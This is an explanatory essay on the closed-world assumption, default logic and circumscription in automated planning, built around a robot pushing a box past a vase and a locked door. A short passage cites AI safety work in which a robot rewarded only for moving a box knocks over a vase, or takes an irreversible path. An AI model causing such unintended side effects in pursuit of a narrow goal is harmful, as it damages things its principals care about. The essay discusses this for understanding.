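# The closed-world assumption in planning, and whether it confines a planner

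## What a planner's description leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, which are programs that work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner takes a description of the current situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal.

A planner's description of the world always leaves out nearly everything. A delivery robot's planner may have entries for rooms, doors and parcels but none for the colour of the ceiling, and such omissions are usually harmless. Eventually, though, the search will depend on something that has no entry, so the planner needs a rule for what a missing entry means. The best-known rule is the closed-world assumption, which treats a basic positive fact as false if the planner cannot derive it from its description. Under the opposite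 rule, the open-world assumption, a fact that the planner can neither derive nor refute is unknown.

### A robot, a box and a door

Take a robot that has to push a box from room A to room B. Its planner works from this description:

- The objects are the robot, the box, the door, room A and room B.
- The facts are in(robot, A), in(box, A) and connects(door, A, B).
- There is one operator, push. The robot can push the box from A to B when both are in A, the door connects A and B, and the door is not locked. Afterwards both are in B and neither is in A.
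- The goal is in(box, B).

In planning, a fact is a single statement about particular things. A state is how things are at one moment, and the planner represents it as a set of facts. An operator is the planner's description of when the robot can do an action and what that action changes. The goal is a statement that has to be true at the end. Objects, facts and operators make up the planner's world model.

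The layout goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it as a planner that searches through world models for one in which the goal is provably true. They built it for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around a suite of rooms.

In the description above, the goal is not yet among the facts, so the planner looks for an operator that would add it. Push is the only candidate, and the planner then checks its conditions. The facts cover the positions of the robot and the box and the connection between the rooms. The description has a word for "locked" but doesn't state whether the door is locked. If the planner requires proof that the door is unlocked, it has no plan until someone adds that fact. If it takes the missing entry to mean "not locked", the plan is a single push.

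In the actual room, the door is locked, a vase stands on the box, and a trolley that could carry the box is nearby. None of this is in the description, so the robot pushes the box into the door, and the vase quite possibly falls off.

When a planner applies an operator, it changes some entries in a list that describes the world. A box moves only when the robot executes the routine that goes with the operator. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished these two events, which ordinary language conflates. In one of their test problems, STRIPS produced a six-step plan for turning on a light switch high on a wall. The robot would push a box under the switch, climb up and turn on the light, with an unnecessary climb on and off the box along the way. The real robot, Shakey, could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches. The plan was still correct for the description, which is the only thing a planner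 can check it against. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) recalls that when Shakey did carry out a plan, the result often differed from the state the planner expected.

### Four questions about what is missing

The description leaves out the lock, the vase and the trolley in different ways, and researchers have written different rules for the different cases.

The planner's description includes the door and the word "locked", but no fact connecting them. Under the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) introduced in *On Closed World Data Bases* for systems that answer questions from a database, the planner treats a fact as false if it doesn't follow from the description. Since locked(door) doesn't follow, the planner concludes that the door is not locked.

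Under the rule of domain closure, an unlisted object such as the trolley does not exist. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, stated the rule as the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. Adopting it makes no difference to the one-push plan, because the planner has no name for the trolley and no operator for loading one either way. The rule starts to matter when a goal contains a word like "every". Suppose the goal were to have every box in room B. Moving the one listed box achieves that only if there is no second box behind the sofa, and the planner needs domain closure to conclude that there isn't one.

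A planner's description can leave out obstacles to an action. Somebody may have bolted the box to the floor, or the doorway may be too narrow. The push operator has no condition about bolts or widths, and the closed-world assumption doesn't rule these obstacles out, because it applies only to facts the description has terms for. The planner needs a default, a conclusion that stands unless there is information to the contrary. In this case, the default is that the action works unless the description gives a reason why it would not. One exact version is circumscription, which McCarthy published in *Circumscription* in 1980. Roughly, it is the conjecture that the only things preventing the push are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

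Whether a locked door is a missing fact or an unnamed obstacle depends on how someone happened to write the operator. The STRIPS operator for going through a door requires the robot to be on the floor, next to the door and in the right room, and the door to connect the two rooms. Fikes and Nilsson included no condition about locks, so a locked door would be an obstacle that their description has no term for. In the box example, the description has a term for a locked door but no entry recording that the door is locked.

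Under the STRIPS assumption, an action changes only what its operator says it changes. Suppose we add the vase to the description with on(vase, box) and in(vase, A), and leave push as it was. After the push, the planner updates the entries for the robot and the box to room B and leaves every other entry alone. The description now has the vase in room A, on top of a box in room B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a similar case, in which a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and fails to update the position of the spoon resting in it.

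People tend to treat these rules as one, with good reason. In the 1978 survey *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter pointed out that the closed-world rule, the rule about change and rules with exceptions all conclude one thing because another does not follow from the description. But the consequences of being wrong are very different. A wrong guess about the lock makes the plan fail, and a robot that checks its own position can detect the failure. With the trolley missing from its description, the planner misses an opportunity, and nobody may ever notice. In the vase example, if the door had been open, the plan would have succeeded by the planner's own test, which checks only that the box is in room B and ignores the broken vase.

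In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an earlier version of that vase example, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path. They located the fault in the objective, which covers one aspect of a large environment and so implicitly gives the rest no weight, and noted in a footnote that this seemed related to the frame problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a small test in which an agent is rewarded only for reaching its target. The agent can take a short path that pushes a box where it cannot be moved back, or a longer path that keeps the move reversible.

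A designer can leave the vase out of the goal or out of the world model, and fixing one omission does not fix the other. If the designer describes the vase fully, including what a push does to it, the planner can predict the breakage. But if the goal doesn't mention the vase, nothing rules out a plan that breaks it. If the designer instead adds "the vase is whole" to the facts and the goal but leaves the push operator unchanged, the planner will treat that part of the goal as satisfied after a push, because the vase was whole before and the operator does not change that.

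### The frame problem and the qualification problem

The rule about change addresses what McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, called the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. They met it while trying to prove, in formal logic, that a person who looks up a telephone number and then dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the directory. They patched the premises but admitted that the patch was "quite ad hoc". With n actions and m properties that can vary, a designer might have to write mn statements such as "pushing the box does not change the color of the walls". Twenty actions and a hundred properties could require two thousand of these statements, nearly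 all of them obvious.

Even once the statements are written, a planner that works by logical proof may have to prove again, after each move it considers, that an object the robot never touched is still where it was. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) observed this in *STRIPS*, a technical note on that planner's design, and chose to list what an operator affects and assume the rest unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested something similar, a "frame" of properties that stay fixed unless the account of an action names them. Logicians have since found more exact solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the technical problem is more or less solved, but philosophers drew from it a broader puzzle that is still open, about how a reasoner could tell which of its beliefs an action bears on.

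The qualification problem concerns what has to be true before an action rather than what follows from it. Nobody can list all the conditions that could stop an action from working. In McCarthy's example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A designer can add each of these conditions to the rule for using boats, but someone will always think of another. Each addition also makes the rule harder to use, and a planner that had to establish every condition first would never act. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes had already considered what might spoil the telephone call in their example, such as a page torn out of the directory, a number deliberately inked over, a blind caller, or a telephone system out of order. They concluded that it was impractical to exclude each difficulty separately and proposed, very tentatively, an operator meaning "normally".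 Similarly, the box's wheels may jam, the robot's battery may run down, or the floor may be wet, and a useful planner has to go ahead without having ruled these out.

### Convenience or confinement

A planner that follows these rules will never produce a plan that uses the trolley, however much time the trolley would save, because its world model contains no trolley. Confinement here means a restriction on what a system can consider or affect, which somebody imposes for that purpose and which holds even when crossing it would serve the system's goal. The box example gives some reason to doubt that the rules are meant to confine the planner, though a reader concerned with controlling present-day AI systems might take them that way. A designer who wanted a safe robot would be unlikely to leave out the vase, and the omission that keeps the trolley out of every plan is the same kind as those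 that send the box, with the vase on top, into a locked door.

That is only a suspicion, but we can test it against the record. Did the researchers who wrote these rules intend to confine a planner, or did they want a program that could finish its search? If the rules made planning feasible, why did later researchers work so hard to relax them?

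## The closed-world assumption: what is not stated is false

Reiter's 1977 report, published as a book chapter in 1978, deals only with databases. The box robot's planner also works from a list of facts, so the definition applies to it directly.

### Reiter's rule

The rule is about basic positive facts. A basic positive fact is a single relation applied to named things, such as connects(door, A, B), with no "not", "or" or "every" in it. Given a database DB, Reiter added the negation of every basic positive fact that DB does not prove:

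DB ∪ {¬P : P is a basic positive fact and DB does not prove P}

Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to a question is whatever follows from this enlarged database, rather than from DB alone as under the open-world assumption.

Reiter illustrates the assumption with a table of who teaches whom. It covers four teachers and three students, so there are 12 possible facts. The database lists four of them and nothing in it implies the other eight, so under the closed-world assumption those eight are false.

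| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | true (listed) | true (listed) | false (no entry) |
| b | false (no entry) | true (listed) | false (no entry) |
| c | false (no entry) | false (no entry) | true (listed) |
| d | false (no entry) | false (no entry) | false (no entry) |

Under the open-world assumption, a query for who does not teach student B returns no names, because the database contains only positive facts and no negative fact follows from them. Teacher c may well teach B without anyone having recorded it. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d.

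Reiter called the empty answer counterintuitive, and most people who use tables would probably agree. Someone who searches an airline's database for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and finds no entry will conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route. In their 1984 survey *Logic and Databases*, Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas observed that every database system already worked this way, but that researchers made the assumption explicit only when they began to describe databases in formal logic. In a 1999 review of Reiter's paper, the database theorist Tomasz Imielinski called the open and closed readings equally reasonable.

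Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, but a program can use them without writing them out. Reiter showed that it can use subtraction to find which teachers do not teach student B. It removes those who provably teach B from the set of all teachers: {a, b, c, d} − {a, b} = {c, d}. The method requires the database to be consistent once the negative facts are added, and sometimes it isn't.

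A fact can follow from a database without having an entry in it. In another of Reiter's examples, a parts database has three suppliers and seven parts, so there are 21 possible facts about who supplies what. The database lists three of them, along with the rules that Foobar Inc. supplies every widget and that whoever supplies a part supplies all its subparts. A program can use these rules to derive eight more facts, and the closed-world assumption makes the remaining ten false. Foobar supplies four of the seven parts, although it doesn't appear in the supply table. Similarly, if the box robot's description contained "it is night" and "every door is locked at night", the planner would have to treat the door as locked, even without an entry for that door.

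New information can overturn conclusions of this kind. If the school now records that c teaches B, the answer to the earlier question shrinks from {c, d} to {d}, although nobody has deleted anything. Classical logic, by contrast, is monotonic, which *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) defines to mean that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from any larger set that includes it. A classical proof depends only on premises that are present, so adding premises cannot invalidate it. The conclusion that c does not teach B depended on the absence of a proof that c does, and the new entry supplies one. The closed-world assumption is therefore a form of nonmonotonic reasoning, and Reiter later generalized the idea in default logic.

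### Facts joined by "or"

Reiter also found that the rule can turn a consistent database into a contradictory one. For example, a database's only entry might be "Pa or Pb", meaning that a or b has the property P. Neither Pa nor Pb follows from this entry, so the rule adds both "not Pa" and "not Pb", which together contradict the entry.

For the box robot, this would happen if the designer knew that the box was in one of the two rooms but not which, and replaced in(box, A) with "in(box, A) or in(box, B)". The planner would conclude that the box was in neither room, which contradicts that statement. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a planner that tests its goal by proof, as STRIPS did, could prove that the box was already in room B and return an empty plan.

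The "or" can also come from a general rule. Gallaire and colleagues describe a database with one fact, that Felix is a cat, and one rule, that every cat is black or white. Neither colour follows from the database, so the closed-world assumption implies that Felix is neither black nor white, which contradicts the rule.

Reiter identified a large class of databases, called Horn databases, that don't have this problem. He proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when the closed-world assumption adds its negations. A Horn database consists entirely of Horn clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "not P, or not Q, or R", which is another way to write the rule "if P and Q, then R". A Horn clause has at most one positive alternative. Plain facts, rules with a single conclusion, and prohibitions such as "the box is not in both A and B" are all Horn clauses. "The box is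 in A or in B" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive alternatives.

If a consistent database contains only basic facts, rules with a single conclusion, and prohibitions, adding the negation of every basic fact it can't prove doesn't create a contradiction. The database and the added negations all hold in a world where the provable basic facts are true and all other basic facts are false. Each rule holds there because if its conditions are provable, so is its conclusion. Each prohibition holds because a database that proved everything the prohibition forbids together would already be contradictory. The argument fails for "Pa or Pb" when neither half is provable, because both halves are then false in that world.

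A database can violate the Horn condition and still stay consistent under the rule. If it contains "Pa or Pb" and also Pa, the rule negates only Pb, which causes no conflict. Reiter did not know of an exact description of all the databases that stay consistent under the rule. The box robot's original list stays consistent because it contains only plain facts.

For databases that do need "or", Minker proposed a weaker rule in 1982, the generalized closed-world assumption. Gallaire and colleagues define it in terms of statements C, each of which consists of basic positive facts joined by "or" and does not follow from the database. A program may add "not P" only if there is no such C for which the database proves "P or C". (C can also be empty, in which case the condition is simply that the database doesn't prove P.)

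Take the database "Pa or Pb" again, and suppose there is a third individual, c. To decide whether to add "not Pa", let C be Pb. The database proves "Pa or Pb" without proving Pb, so the program doesn't add "not Pa". By the same reasoning, it doesn't add "not Pb". It does add "not Pc", because the database proves "Pc or C" only when it already proves C. This avoids the contradiction, and the program still reaches a negative conclusion about c, on whom there is no information.

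Minimal models give another way to describe the repair. A model is a way the world could be that makes everything in the database true, and a minimal model has no more true facts than it needs. This database has two minimal models, one in which only Pa is true and one in which only Pb is. Under Minker's rule, a program negates the facts that are false in every minimal model, which here means Pc. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, point out that the rule matches the minimal models for single facts and their negations but not for compound statements. For example, "not both Pa and Pb" is true in both minimal models, but it does not follow from the database and the negations that Minker's rule adds. The rule also took a lot of computation. In 1984, Gallaire and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown it to be efficient enough for practical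 use in databases with general rules.

### Domain closure and unique names

The answer "c and d" depends on two assumptions besides the closed-world assumption. Domain closure is the assumption that the database names every individual. If the school had a fifth teacher whom the database didn't name, that teacher might belong in the answer too. The unique name assumption is that different names stand for different things. If "c" were another name for teacher b, who does teach B, then c would not belong in the answer. In 1981, Reiter listed all three as separate assumptions behind an ordinary database.

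*Relational Theories* separates domain closure from unique names in its formal definition, which restates a version that Reiter published in 1984. For a database with the names c₁ to cₙ, domain closure is the axiom that everything is identical to c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ. Unique names require an axiom for each pair of names, stating that cᵢ is not identical to cⱼ.

Each assumption can go wrong on its own. Suppose two people take stock of the robot's rooms. One records that the red box is in room B, and the other records that the heavy box is in room B. In fact they saw the same box, which is red, heavy and fragile. Both of them missed a second box behind the sofa in room A. The description has a word for "fragile" but no entry that uses it. Consider three questions:

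- Is the red box fragile? Under the closed-world assumption alone, the planner answers no, because the description doesn't imply that it is. In fact, it is fragile.
- Is every box in room B? Under domain closure alone, the planner answers yes, because every box that the description names is there. In fact, there is a box behind the sofa.
- Are there at least two boxes in room B? Under the unique name assumption alone, the planner answers yes, because two names appear in the entries for that room. In fact, there is one box.

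If the designer dropped one of the three assumptions, the planner would answer "unknown" to the corresponding question but would still answer the other two wrong.

Many ordinary questions can be answered only with all three assumptions. Gallaire and colleagues describe a database that lists Jean and Paul as full professors, Andre as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor, and ask who is not a full professor. To answer "Pierre and Andre", a program needs domain closure to limit the candidates to these four people. It needs unique names to rule out that Pierre is Jean or Paul under another name. It needs the closed-world assumption to conclude from the missing entry full-professor(Pierre) that he isn't one.

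### Negation as failure

To apply Reiter's rule, a program has to establish that no proof exists. This can be impossible, because the search for a proof may go on forever. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analysed a more practical rule, under which a program infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog treats "not" this way. Reiter noted that the closed-world assumption is closely related to this kind of "not", which an earlier language for proving theorems and manipulating a robot's models also included.

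In a Prolog version of the push operator, the conditions would include "not locked(door)". When the program reaches this condition, it tries to prove locked(door). No fact or rule has locked(door) as its conclusion, so the attempt fails immediately and the program treats the condition as satisfied. For a plain list of facts like this one, negation as failure and the closed-world assumption give the same result.

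The closed-world assumption and a Prolog program can give different results once the description contains rules. Suppose two doors share a bolt, and the designer writes "door 1 is locked if door 2 is locked" and "door 2 is locked if door 1 is locked", with no other entries about locks. Neither door is provably locked, so under the closed-world assumption both are unlocked. To prove that door 1 is locked, a simple Prolog program would try to prove that door 2 is, which would lead it back to door 1. It would loop forever and never conclude that door 1 is unlocked.

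Clark justified negation as failure by treating "if" as "if and only if". When the only rules for P are "P if Q" and "P if R", the completed database contains "P if and only if Q or R". When there are no rules for P, the completed database makes P false. Clark proved that every negative conclusion reached through failure follows from the completed database. For the two doors, the completed database contains only the statement that door 1 is locked if and only if door 2 is. This is true whether both are locked or neither is, so we can't infer that they are unlocked. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section, makes the same point with the single rule "p if p".

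A completed database also needs the unique name assumption. A later section of that textbook uses a database of three students, Huan, Manpreet and Karan, as an example. In its completed form, someone is a student if and only if they are one of these three. A program can't infer from this that Kim is not a student unless it can also prove that "Kim" isn't another name for one of them.

The textbook also warns against putting an unfilled variable inside a "not". In a naive program, the query "not teach(X, B)" returns no names, even though teachers c and d do not teach B. The program tries to prove teach(X, B) for any X, succeeds with teacher a, and therefore rejects the negation. To get c and d, the programmer has to put the condition "X is a teacher" first, so that the program tries one teacher at a time.

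### Total knowledge and the locked door

Whichever version a program uses, its negative conclusions are reliable only if its records are complete. Reiter wrote that representing negative facts implicitly "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether teacher a taught student C, the school could not use the convention, because a missing entry might mean either "no" or "don't know". Reiter thought that most applications met the condition. *Towards a logical reconstruction of a theory for locally closed databases* later restricted the rule to the parts of a database that are complete.

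The box robot's description does not meet the condition, because nobody checked the lock. The planner sends the box into the locked door because its reasoning, though valid, relies on the false assumption that whoever wrote the description would have recorded that the door was locked.

The planner also cannot represent that nobody has checked whether something is true. Reiter pointed out that the closed-world assumption leaves no gaps in knowledge, because for every basic fact, the program can infer either the fact or its negation. If the robot had an action for trying the door handle, the planner would have no reason to include it, because it already treats the answer as known.

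The designer cannot easily express doubt about whether the door is locked. The statement "the door is locked or it is not locked" is true of any door, so it adds no information, and the planner still concludes that the door is not locked. The designer could introduce a second term, "unlocked", and write "locked(door) or unlocked(door)". But the planner can prove neither half, so it negates both, and the description becomes contradictory. Under Minker's generalized rule, the planner would negate neither, so it could not prove that the door is not locked and would find no plan.

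If the robot runs into the door and someone adds locked(door) to the description, the planner no longer concludes that the door is unlocked, because that conclusion depended on the fact being absent. It therefore rules out the push. If the designer had instead written "not locked(door)" as a permanent fact, the new entry would have contradicted it, and someone would have had to find and delete the old one.

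The effect of the closed-world assumption also depends on the designer's choice of terms. Suchenek and Sunderraman discuss a database of orders in which most deliveries are late. Recording only the few on-time orders takes less space than recording all the delays, and under the closed-world assumption every other order is late by default. They argue that if designers choose the vocabulary sensibly, the rule amounts to assuming whatever is most likely. In a building where doors are usually unlocked, this is a reason to have a term for "locked" and leave it out of most descriptions. But if the designer of the push operator had required unlocked(door) as a positive fact, the planner would have concluded from the same missing information that the door was not unlocked, and the robot would have stayed where it was. A designer can therefore word the operator's conditions so that missing information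 stops the robot, but the closed-world assumption gives no reason to prefer that wording to one that lets the robot go ahead.

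## Default reasoning and circumscription: what is not stated is normal

The closed-world assumption can't rule out a bolt holding the box to the floor, because the box robot's description has no term for bolts. The planner needs a default to go ahead anyway.

Two formal accounts of defaults appeared in the same 1980 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Reiter's default logic adds rules that let a program draw a conclusion as long as nothing it accepts contradicts that conclusion. McCarthy's circumscription instead adds a formula to what the program knows.

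### The form of a default

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, the report version of the 1980 article, described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default has three parts:

A : B / C

If the program accepts A (the prerequisite), and B (the justification, or consistency check) is consistent with everything it accepts, then it concludes C.

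Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (1999), gives the example of football organisers in Germany, who hold a match unless there is snow in the stadium:

football : ¬snow / takesPlace

The sign ¬ means "not". An ordinary rule, "if there is football and no snow, the match takes place", would require proof that there will be no snow, so nobody could schedule a match in winter. Under the default, the organisers can conclude that the match will take place as long as they have no information that it will snow. If it snows heavily the night before, they withdraw that conclusion.

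We can write the push in the same way:

pushed(box) : moves(box) / moves(box)

A separate, ordinary rule states that a bolted box does not move. If someone finds a bolt and adds bolted(box), the program derives that the box does not move, and the default no longer applies, so nobody has to rewrite it. Reiter called a default normal when its check and its conclusion are the same, as they are here.

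Defaults can also favour caution. McCarthy discusses the rule that if a train may be on the tracks, it is not safe to cross them. As a default, this is

true : on(train, tracks) / ¬safe-to-cross(tracks)

where "true" means that there is no prerequisite. With no information about trains, a person following this rule stays off the tracks. But the person does not conclude that a train is there. That matters to someone hurrying to catch a train at a station across the tracks, who would otherwise decide that it was too late and give up.

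### Extensions

Checking that B is consistent with the original facts is not enough, because two defaults might each be consistent with the facts but contradict each other. Reiter therefore checked each default against the whole set of beliefs that the program ends up with, which he called an extension.

Let W be the facts and D the defaults. For any set of statements S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U that meets three conditions:

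- U contains W.
- U contains everything that follows from U in classical logic.
- If A : B / C is in D, A is in U, and ¬B does not follow from S, then C is in U.

A set E is an extension if E = Γ(E). To find one, we guess a complete set of beliefs E, use it for the consistency checks, and derive everything that the facts and the defaults that pass support. The guess is an extension if the result is exactly E.

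Brewka and colleagues work through an example about a professor, J. The only fact is prof(J), and the only default is that professors normally teach:

prof(J) : teaches(J) / teaches(J)

Suppose we guess that the beliefs are prof(J) and whatever follows from it. Nothing in this set contradicts teaches(J), so the default applies and the derivation produces teaches(J). The guess fails because it did not include teaches(J). If we add teaches(J) to the guess, the derivation returns exactly the set we guessed, so that set is an extension, and it is the only one.

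We could also guess that J is a professor who does not teach. The default then fails its check, so we can derive only prof(J) and its consequences. Those don't include the claim that J does not teach, so this guess fails too. Likewise, a planner can't block the push by assuming a bolt that nothing in its description supports.

Now suppose J is also a department chair. If the description contains the strict rule that chairs do not teach, there is still one extension, in which J does not teach. If it contains only a second default, that chairs normally do not teach, there are two:

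| Guess | Professors normally teach | Chairs normally do not teach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J teaches | applies | fails its check | J teaches: an extension |
| J does not teach | fails its check | applies | J does not teach: an extension |

In 1978, Reiter considered this kind of outcome a defect. His survey discussed the rules "if A cannot be proved, conclude B" and "if B cannot be proved, conclude A", where the result depends on which rule the program applies first. He called default theories that behave this way "clearly unacceptable". Two years later, he took the opposite view in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980), which states as a fundamental premise of default logic that any extension is an acceptable set of beliefs about the world.

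The designer then has to decide what a program should do with several extensions. A sceptical program accepts only what is true in all of them, while a credulous program accepts anything true in at least one. Suppose that boxes normally move when pushed, that display boxes normally do not, and that the robot's box is a display box. The box moves in one extension but not in the other, so only a credulous planner can find a plan to move it by pushing.

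Some sets of defaults have no extension. An example is the single default true : a / ¬a, which lets a program conclude ¬a if it can consistently assume a. If a candidate extension leaves out ¬a, the default applies and adds it. If the candidate includes ¬a, a is no longer consistent with it, so the default doesn't apply and nothing supports ¬a. Reiter proved that normal defaults always have at least one extension, and he claimed that all naturally occurring defaults were normal.

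Reiter and Criscuolo withdrew that claim because defaults that look harmless separately can go wrong together. High school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. If both rules are normal defaults, a program that knows only that someone dropped out of high school concludes that the person has a job. One repair is to change the second default to

adult(x) : employed(x) ∧ ¬dropout(x) / employed(x)

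where ∧ means "and". A program still doesn't have to prove that an adult is not a dropout before it concludes that the adult has a job. But the designer has to foresee that the two rules will interact, which is part of the work that defaults were supposed to save. The new default is also not normal, so the guarantee of an extension no longer holds.

Default logic is also hard to compute with. In classical first-order logic, a program can eventually find a proof if one exists. Brewka and colleagues report that no algorithm can do the same for every default conclusion in first-order default logic. The difficulty is the consistency check, because a program may search forever for a contradiction that doesn't exist.

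To withdraw conclusions, a program also needs a record of which default each one depends on. Reiter's 1978 survey describes a travel-planning program that assumes by default that a traveller starts from Palo Alto and plans the whole trip accordingly. If the traveller turns out to start from Los Angeles, the program has to replace the first leg and perhaps the last, but not the rest. It needs the record to find the affected parts.

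### The closed-world assumption as a set of defaults

The closed-world assumption needs only one kind of default. As Antoniou explains, a designer writes

true : ¬P / ¬P

for every basic positive fact P. In Reiter's school example, the defaults for the eight unlisted facts all apply. There is one extension, and it gives the same answers as the closed-world assumption.

Default reasoning and the closed-world assumption give different results for the database "Pa or Pb", which the closed-world assumption makes contradictory. With defaults, a program that has concluded "not Pa" can derive Pb from the database, so it can no longer assume "not Pb". This gives two extensions, one in which only b has the property and one in which only a does. If the robot's designer knows only that the box is in room A or room B, the planner gets one extension for each room and never concludes that the box is in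 neither.

### Circumscription

A default about individual things doesn't always give a general conclusion. McCarthy considers the default that one block is not on another unless someone has stated that it is. A program can conclude for each named block that it is not on block a, but it can't conclude that there are no blocks on a, because there might be an unnamed block. When the goal is to have every box in room B, the unlisted box behind the sofa creates the same problem for the box robot's planner.

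Circumscription gives the general conclusion directly. Let P be a property and let A(P) be a sentence containing what we know about it. The circumscription of P in A(P) is

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". Φ stands for any property we choose to put in place of P, and A(Φ) is the original sentence with that replacement. The formula has three parts:

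- A(Φ): everything that we know about P is also true of Φ.
- ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)): everything that has Φ has P.
- ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)): everything that has P has Φ.

The formula lets us conclude the third part from the first two. So if a narrower property would satisfy everything we know about P, then P is no wider than that property, and the only things that have P are those that must have it.

One of McCarthy's examples concerns toy blocks, and a version with two blocks is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose we know that a and b are blocks. Let Φ(x) be "x is a or x is b". The first part of the circumscription formula requires a and b to satisfy Φ, and they do. The second requires everything that satisfies Φ to be a block, which we already know. We can therefore conclude that every block is a or b.

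If someone adds that c is a block, the conclusion no longer follows. The first part now also requires Φ(c), so c would have to be a or b, and nothing we know implies that it is. We can choose a wider Φ that includes c, but then we can conclude only that every block is a, b or c.

"Or" causes no contradiction under circumscription either. Suppose we know only that a is a block or b is a block. If we choose "x is a" for Φ, the formula gives "if a is a block, it is the only block". Choosing "x is b" gives the same result for b. Together with what we know, these imply that either a is the only block or b is. McCarthy credits Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes with suggesting the second part of the formula, which prevents a contradiction. Without it, the first choice would imply that every block is a, and the second that every block is b. If a and b are different things, both can be true only if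 there are no blocks, which contradicts what we know.

McCarthy applied circumscription to obstacles to address the qualification problem. Under his rule for moving blocks, a block ends up where someone moves it unless something prevents the move. Separate statements list what can prevent it: the object being moved or its destination is not a block, either one has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" in these statements leads to the conjecture that nothing else can prevent the move. A program then has to rule out only the listed obstacles, and it can use circumscription again to do so, for example to conclude that no block is on top of the one it wants to move.

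A designer could treat the push the same way. If a locked door is the only listed obstacle, the planner assumes that nothing else can stop the box. When someone discovers that a box can be bolted down, the designer adds a statement that a bolt prevents the push, without changing the push rule. Until then, the planner will still plan to push a bolted box. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

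### Minimal models and abnormality

We can describe circumscription, like Minker's rule, in terms of minimal models, but McCarthy's version minimizes one property at a time. He compares two models of a sentence only if they contain the same things and agree on every property except P. A model is minimal in P if there is no comparable model in which some of the things with P lose it and no others gain it.

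Suppose a world contains a, b and a teapot, and we know only that a and b are blocks. All three things are blocks in one model, while only a and b are in another. The second model is minimal, because taking "block" away from either a or b would contradict what we know. McCarthy proved that every conclusion we can derive by circumscribing a predicate P is true in all models that are minimal in P.

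In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of an article published in 1986, McCarthy (1984) proposed a more uniform way to write defaults. The designer uses one predicate, ab, for "abnormal", writes rules such as "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", and circumscribes abnormality. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an example with two birds, Tweety and Chilly. We know that Chilly does not fly, so Chilly must be abnormal. Nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so we conclude that Tweety flies.

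This example doesn't work with the 1980 definition. In one model, Tweety is abnormal and does not fly. To make Tweety normal, we would have to make Tweety fly, but the 1980 definition compares only models that agree on everything except abnormality. This model therefore counts as minimal, and we can't conclude that Tweety flies. McCarthy's new definition lets the designer choose other predicates that may change during the minimization, in this case "flies".

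The designer has to choose carefully which predicates may change. McCarthy's full set of rules about birds starts from the default that things do not fly, which makes every bird abnormal in that respect. If "bird" and the names of the species may also change, the easiest way to reduce abnormality is to have no birds. McCarthy points out that circumscription would then conclude that there are none, unless other facts name particular birds. He suggests recording which predicates may change in a separate "policy" database, and admits that this is somewhat unsatisfactory.

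Everything is unusual in some way, and a penguin's inability to fly is no reason to doubt that it has feathers. McCarthy therefore applied the abnormality predicate, ab, to aspects of a thing rather than to the thing itself, so that a penguin can be abnormal in one aspect and normal in the others. He also used abnormality for the frame problem, but the Yale shooting problem, an example about a loaded gun, soon showed that minimizing abnormality could give unintended results when facts change over time.

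### Missionaries and cannibals

McCarthy's 1980 article introduces circumscription with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. If the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. How can all six cross?

Researchers usually gave a program this puzzle as a set of number triples. Each triple records how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. The program has to get from 331 to 000, which it can do in 11 crossings. McCarthy was interested in the earlier reasoning that leads from the English text to these triples. The triples include only the people and the boat, but the text does not logically imply that nothing else matters.

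He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge. The solver replies that it doesn't say there isn't one, which you have to admit. When you rule out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When you rule that out too, the solver suggests a winged horse, or having some of the party hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row.

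You give up and explain the intended solution. The solver then objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. When you have dealt with that, the solver suggests that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

McCarthy considered it cheating to add to the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. People solve the puzzle without such additions, and he wanted a program to derive the triples from the original text by the same common-sense reasoning.

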